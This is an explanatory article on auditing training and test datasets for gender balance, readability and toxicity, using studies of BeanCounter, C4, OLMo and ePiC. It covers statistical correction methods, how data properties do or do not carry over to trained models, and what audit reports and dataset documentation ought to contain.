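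Nearly half of the total comes from one low-scoring text. If the sample had missed it, the estimated prevalence would be 0.22% and the recall 56%. The overall estimate is therefore hardly more precise than one from a simple random sample of 1,000 texts. Sampling by score helps much more when the classifier gives high scores to most of the toxic texts.

Sampling items by both risk score and number of views worked well at Pinterest. Dobi and colleagues' samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when they gave the scores too much influence, the interval became almost three times as wide as when the scores had moderate influence, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

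Every text must have some chance of being selected for labeling. An auditor who labels only the flagged texts can measure precision but learns nothing about the toxic texts the classifier missed.

### Combining human and machine labels

A human-labelled sample is accurate but small, while a classifier can label the whole dataset but makes errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a later version:

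Estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in the dataset − machine rate in the sample)

Suppose people label a random sample of 1,000 texts and call 5% of them toxic. The classifier flags 3.5% of the same sample and 3% of the whole dataset. This suggests that the sample contains a slightly higher share of toxic texts than the dataset does, so the method adjusts the human rate downwards. With λ = 1, as in the original version, the estimate is 5% + (3% − 3.5%), or 4.5%.

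λ determines how much the classifier influences the estimate, and the auditor chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the classifier's labels are unrelated to the human ones, the best λ is zero and the estimate is the human rate. With a classifier as good as Davidson and colleagues' was on tweets, the auditor would need about a quarter fewer human labels for the same precision.

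This method requires human labels from the dataset being audited, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction can use error rates from another dataset. That makes it more expensive but safer, because unexpected classifier errors make the estimate less precise without introducing a systematic error, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

### Reusing labels for another dataset

Labelling a new sample for every dataset is expensive, so researchers often want to reuse an old one. Wu and Resnick (2024) did this in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. They had crowd workers label a sample of August 2021 comments on news stories and compared the labels with Perspective's scores. They then used the scores to estimate the percentage of comments that were toxic in each week of 2022. The estimates averaged 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit.

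This only works if something about the classifier's errors stays the same across the two datasets. One possibility is that toxic texts have the same distribution of scores in both datasets, and harmless texts also have the same distribution in both. Recall and specificity then stay the same, as the Rogan-Gladen correction requires. The other possibility is that texts with a given score are equally likely to be toxic in both datasets. For example, 30% of the texts that score 0.6 might be toxic in each.

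These two assumptions can lead to very different estimates. Wu and Resnick simulated datasets in which they knew the true prevalence and which assumption was correct:

| Classifier | What stayed the same | True prevalence | Estimate if error rates are assumed stable | Estimate if the meaning of scores is assumed stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Error rates | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Weak | Error rates | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
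| Strong | Meaning of scores | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Weak | Meaning of scores | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the correct assumption, but under the wrong one it was off by 36 percentage points in one case and 65 in the other. The strong classifier was never off by more than about 7 points.

An auditor usually can't tell from the scores alone which assumption is right, and both could be wrong. If a score of 0.6 mostly comes from insults in one dataset and from descriptions of violence in another, it won't mean the same thing in the two datasets. Calculating both estimates shows how much the result depends on the assumption. If the estimates are far apart, the auditor needs new labels.

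### Is BeanCounter less toxic than the web?

Some audits compare toxicity between datasets instead of estimating how common it is. Wang and Levy did this for BeanCounter, their collection of company filings. They took sentences that mention an identity, such as "Asian" or "Christian", and drew the same number of sentences for each term from C4, a dataset of cleaned-up web pages. They then scored all the sentences with Perspective. For the 25 terms they report, the average score was between 59% and 90% lower in BeanCounter. Here are five of them:

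| Term | Average in BeanCounter | Average in C4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 0.011 | 0.109 | −90% |
| Asian | 0.012 | 0.053 | −77% |
| Methodist | 0.005 | 0.021 | −75% |
| Gay | 0.032 | 0.094 | −66% |
| European | 0.011 | 0.026 | −59% |

Matching the terms strengthens this comparison. If Perspective gives higher scores to any sentence with the word "gay", this affects both datasets. Without matching, C4 could have looked more toxic just because it mentions gay people more often.

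Comparisons can be more reliable than the separate figures because some errors cancel out. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the rule for two samples with the same recall and specificity:

Difference in flag rates = (recall + specificity − 1) × difference in prevalence

Suppose that 1% of the texts in one dataset and 3% in another are toxic, and that the classifier has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 99% on both. It flags 1.59% of the first and 2.77% of the second. The comparison gets the direction right but understates the gap, which is 1.18 percentage points instead of 2. The relative difference also shrinks, because both flag rates include false alarms. The first dataset's true toxicity rate is 67% lower than the second's, but its flag rate is only 43% lower. If Perspective made errors at the same rates on company filings and web pages, BeanCounter's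 advantage could be larger than it looks.

But the classifier probably doesn't make the same errors on both datasets. Company filings use a dry, formal style, so even a harmless web sentence may score higher. Sentences with the word "American", for example, average 0.008 in BeanCounter and 0.039 in C4. Toxic sentences could explain this gap if they made up about 4.5% of the C4 sentences and scored 0.7 on average. But the gap would also appear if neither dataset contained any toxic sentences and ordinary web sentences simply scored 0.03 higher. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, especially since all the averages are far below any usual threshold.

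The results for "Methodist" suggest that style explains a good part of the gap. Methodists are not a common target of online abuse, yet the average toxicity for "Methodist" is 75% lower in BeanCounter, almost the same drop as for "Asian". If abuse were the main cause, we would expect a much smaller drop for "Methodist".

Wang and Levy also read some of the highest-scoring sentences. Those in BeanCounter tended to be about animal breeding, medical conditions, or behaviour that a company's ethics policy forbids, while those in C4 tended to attack particular groups. These examples are better evidence of a real difference than the averages, although Wang and Levy don't report how many sentences of each kind they found. BeanCounter very likely does contain less abuse than C4, since companies have strong legal and commercial reasons to avoid it, but the percentages don't measure how much less.

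The BeanCounter paper's comparison with a third collection of text is weaker. The paper describes BeanCounter's average toxicity score of 0.009 as an order of magnitude lower than the 0.10 that other researchers had reported for random passages. Those researchers didn't match the terms or use single sentences, and they may have used an earlier version of Perspective.

Different error rates can make one of two equally toxic datasets look more toxic, as with the newspaper whose writers switched from slurs to hints. Suppose that 2% of the sentences in both web pages and company filings are toxic. If the classifier has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 99% on web pages, it flags 2.2% of their sentences. If it has a recall of 20% and a specificity of 99.9% on filings, it flags 0.5% of theirs, so the filings appear 77% less toxic.

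An auditor can more safely assume that a tool has the same error rates on two sets of texts when their writers, subjects and style are similar, as with two random halves of the same dataset. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating recall and specificity separately for each group in medical studies, and the same advice applies to texts as different as web pages and company filings. An auditor would therefore need a human-labelled sample from BeanCounter and another from C4.

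## Do the figures predict how a trained model behaves?

People audit training data largely because they expect a language model's output to reflect it. Wang and Levy warn that a model trained on the company filings in BeanCounter may generate "he" more often than "she" because the filings contain "he" more often. They also expect such a model to generate less toxic text. Both predictions seem reasonable, since a language model learns by predicting its training text.

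The best test is to train two models on data that differs only in the property of interest and compare their output. Researchers have done this for toxicity and readability, though only with small models. The main evidence on gender comes from comparing existing models' output with their published training data.

Most current models also learn from several datasets, and an audit may cover only one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses to users' requests. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Some developers then add a stage in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as maths questions and rewards correct ones.

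### Gender in a base model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens, with the output of OLMo 7B, an open model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, they drew 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8%. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted the men and women it wrote about.

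The base model's output largely followed the gender pattern in Dolma. Occupations with a higher share of female words in the data also had more women in the output, whatever the opening or settings. But women appeared even less often in the output than in Dolma. In farming, fishing and forestry, for example, their share was about 16 percentage points lower.

Some of this exaggeration may come from the counting method. Thaler and colleagues counted words in Dolma but whole responses in the output, and they discarded responses that contained both male and female words. If every response had three gendered words, each with an independent 60% chance of being male, 21.6% of responses would contain only male words and 6.4% only female ones, so 77% of the responses they kept would be male. The real effect must be smaller, because the gendered words in a response usually refer to the same person.

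### Gender after fine-tuning

Thaler and colleagues also tested two later versions of OLMo 7B, which followed the data much less closely. In the fine-tuning data, 61% of the gendered words that occurred with occupations were male, which happens to match the male share of mentions in *ePiC*. The fine-tuned model wrote about women more often than the base model did. Thaler and colleagues suggest this is because the fine-tuning data was more balanced than Dolma.

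The results for single sectors don't fit this explanation well. Computing and mathematics was the most male sector in the fine-tuning data, at 72%, yet women appeared in that sector 18 points more often in the fine-tuned model's output than in Dolma. Installation and repair leaned slightly female in the fine-tuning data, at 52%, but women appeared there 3 points less often in the model's output than in Dolma.

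The version with preference training over-represented women in most occupations, although all the datasets that Thaler and colleagues examined lean male. In the preference data, the average gender imbalance was 12.8% in the better responses and 20.4% in the worse ones, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would expect this data to make the model write about men. Preference training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, so the model may instead have learned from the difference between them, which favours women. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining the model. The shift towards women could also come partly from the prompts, since the base model got unfinished sentences and the later versions got questions.

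Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. After each stage of training, they asked it for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender, which produced 9,600 stories in total. They used another language model to identify the main character's gender. It was correct for 90.5% of the stories in a separate set where the prompt had stated the gender.

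They report the shift as odds ratios. The odds are the number of female characters for each male one, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are double the base model's. The last two columns of this table show what each ratio would mean for an occupation where the base model made the character female half the time, and for one where it almost never did.

| Latest training stage | Odds ratio | Female share if it was 50% | Female share if it was 1% |
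|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 70% | 2.3% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 73% | 2.7% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 3.14 | 76% | 3.1% |

Most of the shift came with supervised fine-tuning. The later increases are less certain because the confidence intervals of the three ratios overlap widely. Occupation mattered far more than training stage. The model wrote about more women but still followed occupational stereotypes, as the odds that a secretary was female were more than 1,000 times the odds that a carpenter was.

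An audit of the fine-tuning data would not have predicted this. Female words outnumber male words there by 7.7%, so they make up only 52% of all gendered words, and the occupation mentions lean male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure explains the shift. They are probably right about the word counts, but their evidence on occupations is weaker because they labelled the gender of occupation mentions in the users' requests, whereas fine-tuning usually teaches a model to produce the responses. If the responses mention more female engineers than the requests do, they would have missed it. They also didn't audit the preference data.

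### Why a total says little about associations

A dataset can contain more female words than male ones and still associate most jobs with men. Here is an invented example with 3,000 mentions:

| | Female | Male | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of people at work | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| All other mentions | 1,260 | 740 | 63% |
| Total | 1,560 | 1,440 | 52% |

Female mentions outnumber male ones by 8%, about the same surplus as in the OLMo 3 data, because the dataset often describes women as mothers, friends or patients. When a model trained on this text writes about an engineer, its output will probably reflect the first row more than the total.

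Even the first row may hide a stronger pattern. If 290 of the 300 women at work are nurses and the 700 men are spread across other occupations, the female share is still 30%, but a model would learn something very different from this data than from data in which women made up 30% of every occupation. To predict stereotypes, an auditor therefore has to count men and women separately for each occupation, as Thaler and colleagues did.

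Counts also don't measure how a text describes people. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender, fine-tuning increased the variety of content by 0.99 standard deviations in stories about men but by only 0.27 in stories about women. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women could still produce a difference like this.

### Did BeanCounter make models less toxic?

Wang and Levy tested their prediction about toxicity by training two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, on a further billion tokens from BeanCounter. The models then continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Wang and Levy counted a continuation as toxic if its Perspective score was at least 0.5.

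| Model | Toxic continuations before | Toxic continuations after | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.79% | 3.85% | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.24% | 1.84% | 0.090 | 0.089 |

For Pythia, the share of toxic continuations fell by a third, but the average score fell by only 14%. For Phi, the share fell by 18%, or four fewer toxic continuations per 1,000, and the average score fell by only 2%. In a second test of 13 groups, Phi became safer for most of them but not for Jewish, Latino, Mexican or physically disabled people.

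These results agree with the prediction, but toxicity wasn't the only thing that changed in the training data. The new text was also more formal, and almost all of it was about business. A model that answers an aggressive prompt in the style of an annual report will write fewer insults, and it might have done so even if its equally formal training text had contained some abuse. Wang and Levy didn't test this explanation or the one they suggest, which is that the models learned from civil discussions of sensitive topics, such as an exchange between PepsiCo's chief executive and a shareholder.

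Comparing models trained on toxic and non-toxic text of the same kind would help to separate toxicity from style. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the paper that introduced the prompts, describes such a comparison, in which the language model GPT-2 was trained further on either the non-toxic or the toxic part of a collection of web pages. Wang and Levy could have added a similar control by training a third model on an equal amount of ordinary web text that Perspective had scored as non-toxic.

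Perspective produced both the low toxicity scores for BeanCounter and the scores for the models trained on it. If it underrates abuse in formal prose, both sets of scores would be too low and would appear to confirm each other. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity across the field, where researchers used Perspective to filter training data, label examples and evaluate the finished models. A model can then score well because it has the same errors as Perspective. Human ratings of a few hundred continuations would have provided an independent check.

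### What filtering removes

Developers often act on a toxicity audit by deleting the text that the classifier flags. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this removes too much harmless text in African-American English and about LGBTQ people, because Perspective over-flags both. The model then has fewer chances to learn from such text.

Suppose 1% of a dataset is in African-American English, and a filter wrongly deletes 20% of that text but only 2% of the rest. The dialect's share falls to 0.82%. This loss is unfair, but these figures don't show how much worse a model trained on the filtered data would be at understanding the dialect. That depends on how much of the dialect's text remains and whether the filter removed nearly all examples of particular topics or expressions.

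Hartmann and colleagues cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) as evidence of this effect. But Xu and colleagues tested four methods of making an already trained GPT-2 model less toxic, rather than filtering a pretraining dataset. One method was further training on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, and the other three used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select the output.

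They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. They also compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-Aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. With another method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

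The tweets in the second comparison had equivalent content, so a difference in topic can't easily explain the gap. The factor of 400 is an extreme case, though, and a developer would notice that such a model was nearly useless. Crowd workers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets and found that every detoxified model tended to change the subject when the tweet was in African-American English.

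Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments, which contain the biases that cause toxicity classifiers' false alarms. A filter trained on the same comments would probably make the same mistakes, so their experiment supports the argument against careless filtering, but it doesn't measure how much damage such filtering does.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes two abilities that a detoxified model could lose: modelling text *about* a group and modelling text *by* its members, including their dialect. A developer should test both, since a model might handle a newspaper article about Black Americans well and still fail on a message written in African-American English.

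There is also more direct evidence that lowering a dataset's toxicity rate by filtering can make the trained model less capable. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

### When toxic data made a model easier to detoxify

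Li and colleagues ran the kind of controlled experiment that BeanCounter lacks. They trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on the same amount of web text from C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

The table shows average Perspective toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means changing the model's internal activity while it generates text, to make toxic output less likely.

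| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without any treatment, the model with more toxic training data wrote more toxic text, as an audit would have predicted. After each treatment, that model wrote less toxic text than the other. Prompts from *ToxiGen* gave the same pattern. The model's advantage was large with preference training and small with supervised fine-tuning, and in both cases it began to shrink when the 4chan share reached 20%.

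Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough toxic text in its training data to represent toxicity separately from other things. With very little, its internal signal for toxicity may overlap with the signals for unrelated ideas, so that suppressing one disturbs the others. They found that a simple classifier detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of the clean model. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that better detection caused the easier detoxification.

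Strong steering reduced the score of the model with 10% 4chan text to 7.1, but also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Weak steering did very little damage. Strong steering also cut the success rate of prompts designed to produce harmful answers, from 82% to 38.5% for the model with 4chan text and from 80% to 46% for the clean one. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference between 38.5% and 46% could be due to chance.

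Li and colleagues' results show that a dataset's toxicity rate can't predict the finished model's toxicity without information about the later training. It would still be rash to add abusive text to a large model's training data because of this experiment. The models had only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Perspective graded their toxicity, and anyone who gets the untreated model gets the more toxic one. Li and colleagues also say that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment.

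The same toxic text can have different effects depending on how a developer presents it. Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed keeping toxic text but labelling it as toxic, so that the developer can later ask the model for non-toxic text by starting the prompt with the opposite label. Li and colleagues tested a version of this method. Their model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the untreated clean model, but 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, almost the same as the clean model's 31.2. So whether a prediction about toxicity seems correct can also depend on the test.

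### Is readable text easier for a model to learn?

*TinyStories* (2023) describes very small language models that write fluent, almost perfectly grammatical stories after training on simple children's stories. Some researchers took this as a sign that models, like children, learn more easily from simple language. If so, a readability score would help developers choose training data for small models.

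*Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) tested this idea by having a language model write two new sets of stories. The instructions for both sets had the same structure, but one set of stories used a young child's vocabulary and the other used words from the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam. The researchers trained small models on each set, and also on TinyStories and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of filtered web pages. A larger language model then rated the coherence of the training texts and the small models' output.

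| Training data | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Coherence of the data (0 to 100) | Did small models come close to that coherence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 90.1 | Yes |
| New stories for children | 2.2 | 89.5 | Yes |
| New stories for adults | 9.6 | 94.4 | Yes |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 77.4 | No |

Grouping these four datasets by readability would not have predicted how well small models learned from them. The two new sets are more than seven school grades apart, but the models learned to write coherently from both. The adult stories and the web pages have similar grades, but the models learned much less well from the web pages.

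The models trained on adult stories also became coherent sooner. They scored above 85 after one pass through the data, while those trained on children's stories started lower and needed more passes. This doesn't show that difficult words help, because the adult stories were themselves more coherent.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick think repetition matters more than readability. They counted how many different sequences of one to eight tokens occur in 100 million tokens of each dataset. All the machine-written stories had far fewer different sequences than the web pages, so their wording was more predictable. Many of the three- to five-token sequences the models wrote didn't occur in their training data, so the models weren't simply copying.

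The evidence that readability doesn't matter is stronger than the evidence that repetition does. The researchers varied readability between two otherwise similar sets of stories. For repetition, their datasets fall into two clusters, machine-written text and ordinary training text, which differ in many other ways. Their largest model was about 1/200 the size of OLMo 7B, so the results may not apply to models of ordinary size.

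### Training data and test data

All of these experiments concern training data. *ePiC* is mainly a test, and testing a model doesn't change it. The 61% male share describes the people in the stories researchers use to test a model, so it doesn't predict that the model will write about men.

This can affect a score, but usually not by much. Suppose a model picks the right proverb for 60% of the stories with mostly female mentions and 80% of the others. With *ePiC*'s mix of stories, it would score 74.8%. If the test had equal numbers of mostly male and mostly female stories, it would score 72.6%. Rebalancing the test changes the score by only about two points and doesn't show the 20-point gap. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would show it, and *ePiC* has about 650 mostly female stories, enough to measure accuracy on them to within about four points.

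A gap like this could also arise because the mostly female stories happen to illustrate harder proverbs. Researchers could check by swapping the names and pronouns in each story and rerunning the test. If the model's answers change, gender is affecting them.

The toxicity result also has a different meaning for a test. If *ePiC* really contains no hate speech, a good score on it does not show how a model interprets hateful stories. That is a reasonable limit for a test of proverbs, but other tests need toxic text. HateCheck, for example, could not measure whether a classifier finds hate if its hateful sentences were removed.

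Readability doesn't predict how difficult a test will be for a model, either. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's models trained on adult stories did poorly at continuing the children's stories, although a seven-year-old could read those. The models had learned one narrow kind of text, and the children's stories were of a different kind.

A public test can still end up in training data. But OLMo 7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, roughly 15 million times as many as *ePiC* contains, so the gender balance of *ePiC*'s stories could hardly affect how often such a model writes about men. It could matter much more if somebody fine-tuned a small model on *ePiC* alone to write stories for proverbs. In that case, an auditor would also want to know which proverbs have stories about women, since the model could learn to write about women whenever a proverb is about foolishness.

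## How should such an audit be reported?

The usefulness of a figure like ePiC's 61% depends on what the dataset's makers publish with it. Several formats for documenting datasets leave room for an audit but require very little of it.

### What the documentation formats cover

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a list of questions for a dataset's makers. One is whether any of the content might offend, insult or threaten a reader. Another is whether the dataset identifies groups of people, for example by age or gender, and if so, how it identifies them and how they are distributed. Answering the second question comes close to doing a gender audit, but the question is meant for data about real people, and ePiC's characters are invented.

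Data Statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in the same year, describe the people who wrote and labelled the text, including their age, gender and native language. *ePiC* gives some of this information about its crowd workers. They had to be in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, and Ghosh and Srivastava suspect from a general survey of the platform that the workers were disproportionately young, white and college-educated. The paper doesn't give the workers' genders, so a reader can't tell whether the stories are mostly about men because mostly men wrote them.

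Data Cards, a format that Google researchers published in 2022, have fields for descriptive statistics, sensitive attributes such as gender, and known risks. Croissant, a machine-readable format from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, has a responsible-AI extension with fields for biases, limitations, social impact and sensitive information. The bias field holds ordinary prose, so a program can find the field but can't reliably extract a toxicity rate or threshold from it.

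The most widely used format is probably the Hugging Face dataset card. Its suggested structure has five sections and 17 subsections (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*). An audit would fit best under "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, biases and other limitations.

Someone could complete a document in any of these formats and still publish "61% male" without the tool's error rates.

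### What people fill in

In March 2023, Yang and colleagues found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face. Of these, 58% had a card file, but nearly half of the files were empty. The 31% of datasets with some text in their cards accounted for 95% of all downloads.

Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86% had some content in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the section on considerations made up only 2.1% of the text. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if it had any content, so one vague sentence was enough. One card they quote notes that the "percentage of female speakers is mostly lower than 50% across languages". This warning is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether a share is 49% or 5%.

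Other samples look worse. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports on 321 dataset cards. About two thirds of the dataset descriptions had at least partial content, compared with 17% of the sections on dataset creation and 9% of those on considerations.

*Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) examined 11,682 datasets that had a card and at least 500 downloads. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that only 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations, and 3.5% described their source data.

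The gap between 86% and 6.8% is large even allowing for the different samples. The top 100 datasets are unusual, and the researchers may have identified sections differently. Hugging Face has also grown about 43-fold since Yang and colleagues' count, to 1.03 million datasets in September 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a card file for 71% of them but didn't check whether the files had meaningful content.

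These studies looked at which sections the cards contain, so they don't show how many cards include a measurement of gender, readability or toxicity, or how many of those measurements anyone has checked.

### What the law requires

Two rules in the European Union's AI Act might seem to require such measurements. Article 10 covers the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their datasets for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the people the system will be used on.

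This rule doesn't apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending law that took effect in July 2026. The law postponed Article 10 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in the technical standards meant to help developers comply, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union.

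Article 10 doesn't name a metric, a tool or an acceptable error rate. But a developer could hardly show that its data has appropriate statistical properties without measuring something, and for a tool that screens job applicants, gender balance is an obvious thing to measure. A Flesch score would rarely be relevant. The coming standards may be more specific.

The duty falls on the developer of the high-risk system, so Ghosh and Srivastava would not have to audit ePiC for it. The amended Act also lets developers of other systems process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect certain biases. Under the Act, this permission does not oblige them to look for those biases.

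The other rule applies to general-purpose models, including free and open-source ones. Since August 2025, their developers have had to publish a summary of the training data, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". In the section on the overall training data, the Commission requests the types of data (such as text), a size range for each type, and a general description of the content. A developer can provide all of this without measuring gender balance, readability or toxicity.

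The Act has had little visible effect on dataset cards so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 211 of 731,062 cards mention it in a relevant way. In more than half of those 211, the dataset's makers state, often in a sentence or two, that they comply or that somebody else is responsible.

### A minimum report

Neither the law nor the usual formats tell an auditor what to report with a figure. These are the items a reader needs in order to interpret it:

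| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Construct and its definition | "Toxic" can mean swearing, insults or hatred of a group, and each gives a different count. |
| Tool and version | An update can change the result even if the text stays the same. |
| Date of the run | If a service has no version numbers, the date is the best clue to which model produced the scores. |
| Preprocessing | Lost full stops make text look harder, and a tool can't flag anything in the part of a text that somebody has cut off. |
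| Unit of analysis | The same sentence can be 75% male by pronouns and 50% male by persons. |
| Threshold | A collection can be 4% toxic at one threshold and 26% toxic at another. |
| Denominator | A share of *gendered* mentions leaves out everyone whose gender the tool couldn't identify. |
| Baseline | A share of 61% may be a skew relative to the population but not relative to a profession. |
| Validation sample, with errors by subgroup | Error rates from tweets may not hold for stories, and a tool that misses more women than men creates a skew. |
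| Corrected estimate, with an interval | The raw figure may consist mostly of false alarms, and a small validation sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. |
| Examples of flagged and missed texts | Readers can see what kinds of errors the tool makes and whether they agree with the labels. |

Hartmann and colleagues propose several of these items as requirements for a successor to Perspective. They want its developers to state which construct it measures and where that construct no longer applies, and to publish its performance separately for every language. They also want anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity to disclose the model's settings and instructions. They cite as a precedent EleutherAI's *lm-evaluation-harness*, a popular program for testing language models, in which every test has a version number that contributors raise whenever a change would alter the results.

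They also propose that a toxicity score should reflect how many people agree. An auditor using an existing classifier can at least report how often the labellers of the validation sample disagreed.

Examples from the dataset may increase a reader's trust more than extra precision in the scores. One practitioner told Harvey and colleagues that their team had found a few rows that didn't make sense in every public benchmark they used, which made them question the whole benchmark. Another opened a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained gender keywords. A few well-chosen examples in the documentation could have shown this before they opened the dataset. An audit report should include some randomly selected examples, because showing only the clearest cases makes the tool look better than it is.

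### ePiC's three findings in this form

This table contains what *ePiC* reports about its own audit. Square brackets mark the blanks.

| Item | Gender | Readability | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Gender of the people mentioned [definition] | "Language complexity", as measured by Flesch reading ease | "Hate or toxic speech" [definition] |
| Tool | A neural coreference pipeline [name and version] | Flesch formula [program and version] | Classifier of Davidson and colleagues [version] |
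| Date | [blank] | [blank] | [blank] |
| Preprocessing | [blank] | [blank] | [blank] |
| Unit | Mention, and story | Story | [blank, probably the story] |
| Threshold | A story counts as male or female by the majority of its gendered mentions | Not needed | [blank] |
| Denominator | [number of gendered mentions]; 2,500 stories | 2,500 stories | 2,500 stories |
| Baseline | Roughly equal numbers of men and women | American school grades | [blank] |
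| Result | 61% of mentions male; 48% of stories mostly male, 26% mostly female | Mean 66.5, range −41.5 to 112.1 | None found |
| Validation sample | [blank] | [blank] | [blank] |
| Errors by subgroup | [blank] | [blank] | [blank] |
| Corrected estimate and interval | [blank] | [blank] | [blank] |
| Examples of errors | [blank] | [blank] | [blank] |

The most serious omission for the gender count is the name of the coreference pipeline, because without it nobody can repeat the count or look up the tool's error rates. Leaving out the name of the readability program matters less, because anyone can download the stories, run a few programs and see how much the scores vary.

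*ePiC* claims to have found no "toxic speech", but doesn't report how many stories the hate-speech classifier labelled as offensive rather than hateful. If there were any, the claim would be wrong by most definitions of toxic speech, even if the classifier were perfect.

A complete report doesn't have to be long. Here is one for the gender count, in which the tool, the date and all the numbers except the 2,500 stories and the 61% are invented:

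> We counted names, nouns and pronouns that refer to male or female characters. CorefTool 3.1, run on the unedited stories on 4 May 2021, found 12,400 gendered mentions in 2,500 stories, of which 61% were male. It assigned no gender to another 2,900 mentions of people. In a random sample of 250 stories, two readers found that 58% of gendered mentions were male, while the tool found 60%. The tool found 95% of the male mentions and 88% of the female ones, and it most often missed women who appear only by name, such as "Priya" in story 816. Our corrected estimate is 59% (95% interval: 57% to 61%), compared with 50% for an even split.

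This is about as long as a small table of results. It leaves out the threshold because a count of mentions doesn't have one.

### How much labelling would it take?

The validation sample takes the most work. The next table gives rough estimates, based on guesses about the minutes and seconds needed per text. If 0.2% of texts in the web corpus are toxic and the auditor wants to estimate that share to within 0.1 percentage points, a simple random sample would need about 7,700 texts.

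| Task | Texts | Time per text | Labellers | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePiC: check the oddest readability scores | 50 | 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| ePiC: mark the gender of every mention in a sample | 250 | 2 minutes | 2 | 17 |
| ePiC: look for hate speech in every story | 2,500 | 30 seconds | 3 | 63 |
| Web corpus: label passages of 100 words | 7,700 | 40 seconds | 3 | 257 |
| Web corpus: label pages of 1,000 words | 7,700 | 4.5 minutes | 3 | 1,733 |

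A full check of ePiC would take one person about two weeks. The gender sample can be small because it only has to correct the tool's count. If the difference between the male share counted by hand and the tool's typically varies by 15 percentage points from story to story, a sample of 250 stories gives a margin of error of about two points.

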